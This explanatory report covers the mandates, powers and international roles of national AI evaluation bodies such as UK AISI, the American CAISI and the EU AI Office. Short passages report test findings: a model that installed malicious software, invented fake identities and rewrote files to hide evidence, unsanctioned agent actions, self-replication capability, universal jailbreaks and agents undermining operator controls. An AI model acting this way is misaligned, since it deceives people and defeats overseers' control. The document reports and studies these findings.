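# Government mandates for national AI safety evaluation bodies and their role in international governance

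## What national AI evaluation bodies are and how they began

A national AI evaluation body is a public organisation that a government or the European Union has tasked with testing advanced AI models and studying their risks. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own the same month. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten countries besides the UK had a similar body by November 2026. People often call all these bodies "AI safety institutes", though several have other names and one, the EU's AI Office, is mainly a regulator.

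Most national AI evaluation bodies cannot order a company to do anything. They test models, usually with the developer's agreement, and report their findings to ministers, the developer and sometimes the public. Their influence therefore depends heavily on what others do with the results.

### Frontier models and how to test them

Governments use the word "frontier" for the AI models that worry them most. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU applied it to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and drafting letters. The standard rises as the technology improves, so a frontier model of 2023 is not one now. Some lawmakers need a line they can enforce,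 so they instead set a threshold for the computation used in training. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), California's Senate Bill 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A fixed threshold is easier to apply, but it does not adjust as models change.

An evaluation is a structured test of such a model. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the UK government's institute, lists what the government wanted to test. The list mixes what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its protections hold, though these are worth distinguishing.

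A capability test measures what a model can do when someone asks it to. UK AISI gives models hacking tasks ranked by how much experience a human would need to complete them. The success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, as the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

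In a safeguards test, evaluators try to break the protections a developer has put around a model. They might look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round the model's safety rules. The same department reported that this search took UK AISI's testers minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, roughly a forty-fold improvement. The testers still found a way round the protections of every system they tried.

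Behaviour here means what a model does without being told to. In a 2026 test of Anthropic's Mythos model, UK AISI researchers saw it try to install malicious software, invent fake identities to win people's approval, and then rewrite files to hide the evidence. Nobody had specifically instructed it to do this, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, and the researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

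The gap between a model's capability and its behaviour can be large. In UK AISI's tests of self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself across the internet, success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. Yet in December 2025 the institute had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously, as the news site Transformer reported in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A minister who saw only the first finding would get a very different picture from one who saw both. One test can yield both kinds of evidence, though. Schwab and colleagues note that during capability testing, UK AISI recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten evaluation runs.

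A capability score also depends on how hard the testers try. They adjust prompts, tools and settings until the model shows what it can do, which specialists call capability elicitation. If they do this badly, they underestimate the model. A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure, because a model that fails a dangerous task may just have had the wrong tools. The UK government acknowledged from the outset that evaluations might never find the full extent of a model's capabilities, and wrote that the institute would not declare any system "safe".

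Some researchers doubt that testing a model by itself reveals much about its effects in actual use. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports this objection and another, that developers can game the usual tests. The tests still have some value, but both objections are reasons to treat a good result as one piece of evidence about a model and not as proof that it is safe.

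### Evaluator, standards body, regulator, funder

Suppose a new model can give real help to someone making a chemical weapon. An evaluator discovers this and measures how much the model helps. A standards body specifies how to run such tests so that two laboratories get comparable results for the same model. A regulator can demand the results, order the developer to fix the problem and fine it for refusing. A research funder pays a university team to look for a way to remove the dangerous knowledge without ruining the model.

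Official documents often distinguish AI safety institutes from bodies that supervise or regulate AI, although discussions of the institutes routinely conflate them. In the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, leaders listed safety institutes, research programmes and supervisory bodies separately. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores countries on whether they have a safety institute and, under a separate criterion, on whether some authority holds regulatory powers over AI, so a country can meet the first criterion and fail the second.

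UK AISI is primarily an evaluator, so it can warn the prime minister about a risk, but he decides how to respond. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

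These jobs overlap in some organisations. The US institute sits within NIST, the national standards agency, so its testers work alongside people who write technical guidelines. Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing standards, which means working out good practice and writing it up, from setting them, which means turning guidelines into rules that are often enforceable. Most evaluation bodies do some standards development. The EU AI Office goes much further, as it can request information from developers and impose sanctions, which Variengien and Martinet pointed out in *AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

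Whether these bodies should fund research is less clear. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) should avoid becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its most valuable asset and it must not overstretch them. But AISI already runs grants, so the question is how much grant-making it should do.

Governments mostly stopped short of making these bodies regulators, partly for the sake of speed. A minister can open a testing institute without legislation, but a power to compel companies requires it. Governments also did not think they knew enough to regulate well. The UK government, which said its institute was "not a regulator", wrote that it could develop effective rules only if it understood the technology better, and it presented the institute as the way to gain that understanding.

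Araujo and colleagues also make a practical case for separating testing from enforcement. A small technical body with no power to punish avoids a lot of procedure and politics and can hire quickly, and companies may be more willing to show it unreleased models. The think tank CFG made a similar point about the EU AI Office in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, suggesting that an organisation may struggle to win companies' trust if it both tests their models and enforces the law against them.

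A weakness of this argument is that companies' goodwill can run out. Araujo and colleagues themselves suggest that companies cooperate partly because they expect tougher measures if they refuse. That expectation will fade if no law ever comes. They also report a worry that the voluntary arrangement itself reduces support for regulation. In Britain, at least, support has recently grown. In November 2026, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in the country's approach to AI (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

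### Bletchley and Seoul

The institutional model came from Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and in September renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Besides doing safety research, it was meant to find new uses for AI in public services and strengthen the country's AI capabilities. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, it kept the safety research and evaluations. The other tasks stayed in the ministry, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*.

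The occasion was a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In his speech at the AI Safety Summit (2023), Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the institute was needed because until then only the companies that built new models had tested their safety, and that this "must change."

At Bletchley, the signatories of the Declaration, including China, resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop "relevant public sector capability". On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met to discuss testing with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), these governments accepted an increasing role in ensuring external testing of frontier models, both before and after release. They also planned to share results with other countries in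 which a developer would deploy the model, when they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", a condition that leaves governments plenty of room to withhold results.

The first institutes had unequal resources. Britain's AI Safety Institute said in its third progress report that by February 2024 it had 23 technical researchers, hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing models before release. The American institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million, roughly a tenth of the British institute's funding. Japan set up an institute that February, the EU opened its AI Office in early 2024, and Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre.

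A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, linked these bodies. The governments from the testing session at Bletchley, ten countries and the EU, signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They called for a reliable and reproducible body of evidence to inform policy, said they would try to make their technical methods compatible, and said they aimed to form an international network, which began work later that year.

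CFG noted that governments at Seoul also agreed to develop shared thresholds with the companies, including the point at which a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without proper safeguards. Such thresholds matter for testing because they establish which results call for action. National law has lagged behind this agreement. Schwab and colleagues catalogued 127 prohibitions on AI in twenty jurisdictions, excluding the US and China. As of July 2026, none of them defined a capability threshold at which it would take effect.

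### The early descriptions, two years on

Most people's picture of these bodies comes from an October 2024 study by Araujo and colleagues. They found seven jurisdictions with an institute or something like it, and called the British, American and Japanese ones a "first wave". These three were technical government bodies that focused on the safety of advanced models, not AI policy more broadly, and had no regulatory powers. The British and American institutes had recruited well-known researchers such as Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback. CFG's comparison from the same year reached much the same view and treated the EU AI Office as the outlier, with a heading stating that it "is not an AI Safety Institute".

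UK AISI still cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its own findings, and that no binding law outside the EU required a developer to have its model evaluated.

The description of the bodies' purpose is now less accurate. Britain's founding paper had included biased outputs and effects on democracy among the things to test. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute and told an audience in Munich that its staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He described work on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and the loss of human control, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. The US institute, another of the founding bodies, also dropped "safety"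 from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though it has since changed its name again. Araujo and colleagues had thought a second wave of institutes, perhaps in developing countries, might put more weight on innovation. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, pointed to India, which was then consulting on an institute.

UK AISI remains an evaluator, but it now also has a role in setting the rules for evaluation. In 2024 Britain left standard-setting to a separate hub under the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK AISI is now to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries.

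Araujo and colleagues thought that being part of government probably helps an institute get access to models, and for a while they seem to have been right. In September 2026, however, the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI regained access after 17 days. An institute that belongs to one government is exposed to that government's relations with another, a risk that a private testing firm might have avoided. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, seemed to concede this in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, where he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

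The label "AI safety institute" is no longer a good guide to what a given body does. Evidence is needed to establish what the mandates require, how they steer staff towards researching some risks and away from others, and whether the results help states coordinate, as the governments at Bletchley and Seoul said they would.

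## What the founding documents require, country by country

A mandate is the set of tasks, limits and powers that a government gives to a public body. Most national AI evaluation bodies first received theirs through a policy paper, a press release or a minister's announcement, without a vote in parliament. South Korea is the clearest exception because its parliament wrote an AI safety institute into law, although the institute opened before the law passed.

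The documents also differ in how detailed they are. In the United States, the president gave the institute deadlines in days and listed the topics on which it had to write guidance. The British government described a mission and gave examples of how the institute might pursue it. Several other countries published little more than an announcement.

### Who issued the mandates, and in what form

Britain's mandate is a command paper, a policy document that a minister presents to Parliament without needing a vote. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023), then the technology secretary, told the chair of a House of Lords committee that Rishi Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October 2023 and that the government had published its functions and scope on 2 November. The paper did not set up a separate legal entity. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation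 and Technology, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*.

"Introducing the AI Safety Institute", the UK government's founding paper, mostly describes what the institute "will" do, such as run evaluations and pursue research. These are plans and put no legal duty on anyone. The government also left the institute free to change its activities within its mission, which is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI suddenly improves. That mission is broad enough to cover most AI projects.

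The American institute got its mandate from the president through the Department of Commerce. In the autumn of 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order that gave the department a list of duties on AI. The same week, the department announced the institute that would help it carry them out in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The institute's host, NIST, is part of the department. The announcement covered the institute's tasks in a single paragraph. The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks.

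In October 2024, the White House gave more exact instructions in a national security memorandum, a presidential order to federal agencies. The memorandum uses the mandatory "shall" and gave the institute 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release and to issue guidance for developers. It also gave the institute 270 days to send the president the first of its yearly reports. The next administration rewrote the institute's role, so all of this describes only the original institute.

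The European Commission, the EU's executive, acted alone in establishing the EU AI Office. Its founding text, the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), has numbered articles. EU legislators had reached a political agreement on the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, but had not yet adopted it. The Commission wanted to start preparing at once, so most of the Office's tasks concern a "forthcoming Regulation".

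The European AI Office is less independent than its name suggests. It is part of the Commission's Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology and works under that department's annual management plan. The Commission added a footnote clarifying that it is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules.

South Korea's institute has a statutory basis, although it opened before the law passed. The science ministry opened it in November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul (The Asia Business Daily, *'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens in Pangyo*). Its host is ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The act merged nineteen bills, according to the OECD's AI policy database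 entry *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), a commentary by a Washington think tank, summarises Article 12 of the Act as establishing the institute under the science ministry. The institute's tasks are to analyse risks, develop standards and technologies for safety evaluation, and cooperate with other countries on AI safety. Article 12 is still titled "AI Safety Institute" in the version that the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) published after the Act's January 2026 amendment.

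Japan also has both an institute and an AI law, but the two are much less closely connected. The government set up the institute by administrative decision, opening it in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry. The Government of Japan's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), roughly an act to promote the research, development and use of AI technology, came later. Its first article creates one body, an AI Strategy Headquarters. Its four chapters cover general provisions, basic measures, a national AI plan and that headquarters, and none is about the safety institute. Companies therefore have to look outside the law to find out what the institute is for, while Korea's law explains its institute's purpose in Article 12.

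The other mandates are shorter. In 2024, Singapore designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its safety institute. Canada's innovation minister launched an institute inside the ministry in November 2024 and relied on CIFAR, a research organisation, and the government's National Research Council for much of the research. Australia announced its institute a year later, within the industry department, to monitor and test new AI systems and share its findings with the rest of government.

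France and India decided to coordinate laboratories they already had. In January 2025 the French government announced INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, without giving it its own legal structure. The economy ministry and a security secretariat under the prime minister steer it. Its members include the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and LNE, the national testing laboratory. India's IT minister announced an institute the same month on a "hub and spoke" model. The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, and the spokes are universities and other research institutions.

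Kenya had no dedicated institute when it joined the international network of institutes at the network's launch in November 2024. It therefore took on an international role before it had a founding text setting out a Kenyan evaluator's domestic duties.

### Six kinds of task

These documents cover six kinds of task: testing models, doing research, writing guidance or standards, advising government, exchanging information, and representing the country abroad. The table shows how each applies to the four bodies with the fullest mandates. "Required" means the text uses "shall", "will" or an equivalent, and "permitted" means it uses "may" or "could". "Own account" marks a task that the Korean institute lists on its website but ITIF's summary of the Act omits.

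| Task | UK AISI | US institute (original) | EU AI Office | South Korea's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models | Required | Required, if developers agree | Required | Own account |
| Do research | Required | Required of its parent department | Required, for evaluation tools only | Required |
| Write guidance or standards | Permitted | Required | Required | Required |
| Advise government | Required | Required | Required | Own account |
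| Exchange information | Required, through voluntary channels | Required | Required | Own account |
| Represent the country abroad | Absent | Absent, but required to work with allies | Required | Own account; the Act requires cooperation |

All four bodies test models or plan to, and Britain's testing has the widest scope. The UK government included open-source models as well as restricted ones, and even systems built for a single task if they could do a lot of harm. It also expected some tests to take place after release, when evaluators could use incident reports and data on how people use a system.

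The White House gave the American institute a narrower remit. Its first tests were to check whether a model could help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious actions by itself, or automate the building of other models with the same abilities. Privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression were in scope "as appropriate". Nuclear risk went to the Department of Energy, and classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency. Agencies considering a model for national security purposes had to assess it themselves.

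The American duty to test was also weaker than the word "shall" suggests. In its memorandum, the White House told the institute to "pursue" voluntary testing of two models, "subject to private sector cooperation". Companies had no obligation to take part, so the institute could have met its duty just by asking, even if every developer had refused.

One of the EU AI Office's tasks is to investigate possible breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, and it can evaluate models as part of an investigation. Unlike UK AISI, which tests a model to find out what it can do, the Office may test one because somebody has complained that its developer broke the law.

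According to ITIF's summary, South Korea's Act covers developing evaluation methods. Running evaluations appears in the Korea AI Safety Institute's department chart, *Organization*, which lists a section that classifies risks, evaluates AI and builds the infrastructure for evaluation. The Korean institute may also have a less clear focus on frontier models than the British one. ITIF complains that the Act defines an "AI system" so broadly that it could include statistical models in spreadsheets. That is mainly a problem for the companies the Act regulates, but it also leaves an institute working under the same law with no obvious instruction to put the most advanced models first.

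The British paper gives the most space to research. The government gave examples of three sorts of project: tools for governance, such as a secure way to prompt a model with sensitive data; better evaluation methods, including work on why evaluators underestimate what models can do; and new approaches to making AI safer. The institute was to concentrate on research that universities and companies could not or would not do. This is a sensible rule for a small organisation, but it is hard to follow because companies keep some of their research secret.

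The EU decision tasks the AI Office with developing tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating models, but not with research in general. The Office works with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, another Commission body, on the testing itself. In the United States, the White House told eight departments and agencies, including Commerce, to prioritize AI safety research, but it did not single out Commerce's AI Safety Institute.

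The American text is by far the most specific about guidance. The institute was to advise developers on how to measure dangerous capabilities, prevent and deal with misuse such as harassment and impersonation, check that protections work, and manage risk from the planning of a model through to its release. Developers did not have to follow this guidance, but federal agencies that released models trained largely on biological or chemical data had to follow the institute's guidance on those subjects where this was appropriate and feasible.

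ITIF doubts that governments should write technical standards at all. It accepts that South Korea's science ministry should bring firms together and support their work on standards, but argues that government-written standards tend to lag behind industry practice and not be adopted abroad. This seems right for many ordinary technical standards but is less convincing for tests of dangerous capabilities. The UK government pointed out in 2023 that most such tests took place inside the leading companies, that they had no common quality standard, and that outsiders could not verify the results. If industry alone wrote the standard for these tests, developers would decide how rigorously to test their own models.

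The American duty to advise government is again the most demanding. Each year the institute was required to tell the president what its tests had found, whether any of the problems needed fixing and whether the fixes worked, and whether its testing methods were scientifically adequate. The last requirement is very good because it made the institute tell the president how far to trust its results. The UK government promised clear communication about the limits of evaluations but did not require a regular report.

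South Korea's Act seems to divide advisory work between two bodies. Article 11 lets the government designate a separate AI Policy Center, which supports the national AI plan, studies the effects of AI on society and forecasts what new laws the country will need. But the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* also lists policy research, AI impact assessment and responses to national security risks among the institute's responsibilities, so the two bodies could easily end up doing the same work.

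Information exchange is one of UK AISI's three core functions, along with testing and research. Competition law and worries about intellectual property make it hard for AI companies to share information with each other, and they had no clear channel for sharing it with the government, so the UK government suggested that the institute "could act as a trusted intermediary". It also suggested a process for the public and academics to report harms from AI systems, and a panel of experts from different parts of the world to help assess risks. These were options that the institute could drop without departing from its mandate.

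The White House required any federal agency that tested an AI system to send the results to the American institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified material. It also made the institute the government's main point of contact for AI companies. If any agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer and pass on recommendations for reducing the risk. This probably appealed to developers, who would otherwise have had to deal with several agencies.

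South Korea's institute focuses more on domestic industry and academia. It describes itself as a platform for Korean companies, universities and research institutes to share information about safety technology and policy, and 24 organisations signed a cooperation agreement with it when it opened. The EU AI Office's task is to help member states' national authorities exchange information on prohibited and high-risk uses of AI.

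### International cooperation and national influence

All four of these mandates have an international part, but the governments wanted different things from it.

The EU decision requires the AI Office to cooperate internationally. Under Article 7, the Office "shall contribute to international cooperation on AI", and the first item on the article's list of ways to do this includes "promoting the Union approach to trustworthy AI". The Office's officials therefore meet foreign evaluators partly as advocates for the EU's approach. The Office must also stay in line with the EU's existing positions, and the decision leaves foreign policy to the EU's diplomatic service.

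South Korea's Act also makes international cooperation one of the institute's tasks, but ITIF's summary of the Act doesn't mention influence. That ambition comes from the Korea AI Safety Institute itself, which calls itself "the national representative in AI safety" in *Collaboration* and aims to form partnerships that will lead to a global framework for governing AI. Its *Vision & Mission* states its hope of becoming a hub for the Asia-Pacific region and lists support for Korean AI companies as one of its three main aims. Such support is normal for a Korean public body, but it could become awkward if a Korean model did badly in a test that the institute ran with foreign partners.

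The British paper commits the institute to some international work and leaves some optional. It says the institute "will" share its findings with international partners, on the conditions the governments had agreed at Bletchley, and "will" house the secretariat for a scientific report on advanced AI under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. That report was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. The paper lists the wider job of helping governments share information with each other only as something the institute's work "could include".

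The British government also said openly that it expected the institute to make the country "a global hub for safety research" and deepen its "stake in this strategically important technology". It wrote in its press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, that the plan was meant to "cement the UK's position as a world leader in AI safety".

The United States limited its AI safety institute's partners from the start. The Department of Commerce announced that the institute would work with similar institutes "in ally and partner nations", including Britain's, to align and coordinate their work. In May 2024, when the department published the institute's strategy and a plan for a global network, it added a political reason for cooperating, saying that the rules for AI should be "written by societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust". Most allies could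 accept that aim, but it excluded some countries.

By October 2024 the White House was putting more emphasis on national interests, calling the building of testing infrastructure essential to "preserving United States AI leadership". It told the institute to share the results of its first pre-release tests with the president's national security adviser, other agencies where appropriate, and the model's developer. This part of the institute's orders did not tell it to share results with foreign institutes, though it could still do so under other arrangements.

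A country can seek influence and still be a good partner. If its institute designs better tests than anyone else, other countries will probably adopt them, and its government will gain standing by being useful. But if an institute with orders to protect its country's lead finds that a rival country's model is unsafe, other governments have reason to discount the result because the institute has a stake in it, even though the test may be sound. The British paper, the EU decision and the testing provisions of the American memorandum do not address this problem. None of them requires the institute to share a test result when another government asks for it.

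### Where to put an evaluator

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute as a new unit in a ministry, a design that can start quickly. The institute needed no new law and took over a research team that the Frontier AI Taskforce had already assembled. It got priority access to the government's new AI supercomputers and could call on experts from defence and national security. By early 2024 it had 22 partner organisations.

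UK AISI's weakness is its lack of independence. The department that runs it also kept the taskforce's work on promoting AI, and the government presented safety work partly as a means to "pave the way for increased adoption" of AI in Britain. These aims are usually compatible, but if the institute found a popular model dangerous, it would be reporting to a minister who also had reasons to want people to use it.

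The United States put its evaluators in NIST, an agency with a long history of developing measurements and standards. NIST can use what its testers learn about a model directly in its guidance for developers. Standards work also needs the trust of companies, which NIST had built over decades as an agency that does not regulate them.

A civilian standards agency is poorly suited to secret work. The UK government argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because these depend on "very sensitive knowledge". In the United States, other agencies held much of that knowledge, so the White House gave the institute the unclassified tests and divided the classified ones among them. For chemical and biological threats, it asked the institute, the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security to draw up a joint plan within 210 days. The duty to share results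 within 30 days was an attempt to bring the findings together. It could work, but the institute would always depend on other agencies for much of its information.

The EU put its evaluators inside a regulator, which can therefore act on a finding without first passing it to another organisation. The staff who discover that a model breaks the rules work in the same office as those who prepare the Commission's decision on it, and the AI Act gives that decision legal force. UK AISI, by contrast, depends on others choosing to act on its findings.

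A regulator also has many duties besides testing. The founding decision gives the Office nineteen lettered tasks, only two of which concern evaluating models. The others include running the secretariat of an advisory board, supporting start-ups and monitoring AI markets. The Commission also expected to fill the Office's official posts with staff who already worked in the directorate, and who may not have the skills to test a frontier model. An office like this usually has to put legal deadlines ahead of testing.

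France and India show why a country might choose a hub that coordinates existing institutions. France already had a laboratory that tests products, an agency that defends computer networks and a computer science institute. By coordinating them, it could use their expertise without recruiting a new team from the small pool of specialists that AI companies also hire from. India has even more reason to spread the work, because it has many universities and many languages in which a model might fail.

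But a hub has to rely on partners that have their own priorities. A university laboratory may prefer research it can publish to repeated tests of the same model, and a cybersecurity agency will put an attack on a hospital ahead of an AI evaluation. If a company offers a model a week before its release, the hub has only days to find a partner with available staff, the right skills and permission to handle confidential material. Smaller countries may still find this the best design available to them, since most could not hire a team as large as Britain's.

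## How governments change a mandate, and what a statute would fix

A minister who creates an evaluator by press release can change its mandate the same way. The American body has had three names since 2023, and Congress has never passed a law to establish it. In Britain, two parliamentary committees called for AI legislation in autumn 2026, and much of the debate there is about whether the institute or another body should have legal powers.

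### Three names for one American body

The American institute began under Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked within a week of returning to office in January 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The institute stayed open because it belonged to the Department of Commerce, but it had lost the order behind many of its tasks and did not receive a new list for more than four months.

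On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced in a press statement that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the center six tasks, which differ a good deal from the institute's tasks under Biden.

| Subject | Original mandate, 2023–24 | List of June 2025 |
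|---|---|---|
| Testing | Voluntary; at least two models before release | Voluntary; no number or deadline |
| Risks | Cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, models acting by themselves; privacy and discrimination "as appropriate" | "Demonstrable risks", with cyber, biological and chemical ones as examples |
| Rival countries' models | No specific task | Evaluate them, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
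| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | Absent |
| Report to the president | Yearly, including on the quality of the test methods | Absent |
| Work abroad | Align with institutes in allied countries | Guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation; ensure US dominance of standards |

FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the body's main role was "more or less the same", while Investing News Network saw a sharp departure. FedScoop was mostly right about the center's domestic work, since it still makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified tests and writes guidelines with the rest of NIST.

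The center's international work changed much more. It was supposed to align its work with allied institutes, but now it also has to protect American companies from those allies' rules if Washington finds them excessive. If a European official shares a worrying test result with the center, the center may have to argue against Europe's response. Cooperation is still possible, but the official has a reason to be careful.

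Lutnick also did not say whether the older instructions still applied. The June statement neither repealed nor mentioned the October 2024 national security memorandum that required the yearly report to the president. A press statement can leave out earlier instructions without explanation, whereas a legislature amending a law normally has to say which words it is removing.

The next addition came from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended that NIST work AI incidents into the methods that governments and companies already use to respond to cyber-attacks. The result came in October 2026, when NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers, which the center wrote with the NSA and CISA. The practices cover AI agents that undermine an operator's controls without being instructed to.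 They include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work and notifying the government, as ExecutiveGov reported. Lutnick's list had no explicit task on such incidents, but the center's mandate was loose enough for it to take one on without an amendment.

The center's leadership changed in April 2026, but its tasks did not. Collin Burns lasted less than a week as director. The White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement, former Energy Department official Chris Fall, left after three months, and NIST's director became acting head.

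The center was also losing influence to other parts of government. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. Cybersecurity is the first risk on the center's list, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the White House named the Commerce Department as a participant and not CAISI.

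The third name came from an executive order that Trump signed in late September 2026. The order directs the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists the six tasks of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

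So the order changed no tasks, but that autumn the administration gave some closely related work to others. Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI risks. Its remit covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Leading developers also signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to commission independent outside assessments of their models. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing has if companies hire their own evaluators.

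The Associated Press, which interviewed Koepke, also found a change that no public document records. Two former officials said in its *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money, and both could be right. This may be the most important change since 2023 for anyone relying on the center's results, and people outside government learned of it only because somebody talked to a reporter.

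### Bills to put the center into law

Members of both parties want Congress to give the center a legal basis. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft is nearly 270 pages long and covers the center in its second section, straight after the definitions. The center would develop voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security, evaluate AI systems and monitor the technology's progress, with $100 million a year authorised for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

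In the United States, an authorisation permits spending up to a certain amount, but a separate appropriations law has to provide the money. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center.

The draft would also have NIST and the Energy Department lead American work on international AI standards and form coalitions with like-minded governments. The sponsors' summary expressly excluded China. Putting this policy in statute would mean that Congress had to pass a new law to end it, whereas a president can quickly drop a policy set by the executive branch.

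On 25 June the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a shorter bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, according to the committee. The bill would establish the center by law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials it had then. It would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. Obernolte, who sponsored this bill too, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

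The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, thought even the higher figure might be too low. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, he promised to work on the number later, without endangering the bill. The bill also provides for a study of whether the center should become a separate agency within the Commerce Department, and of what further authority and money it needs (House Science Committee, 2026). The members agreed that the center should exist but put off deciding how large or powerful to make it.

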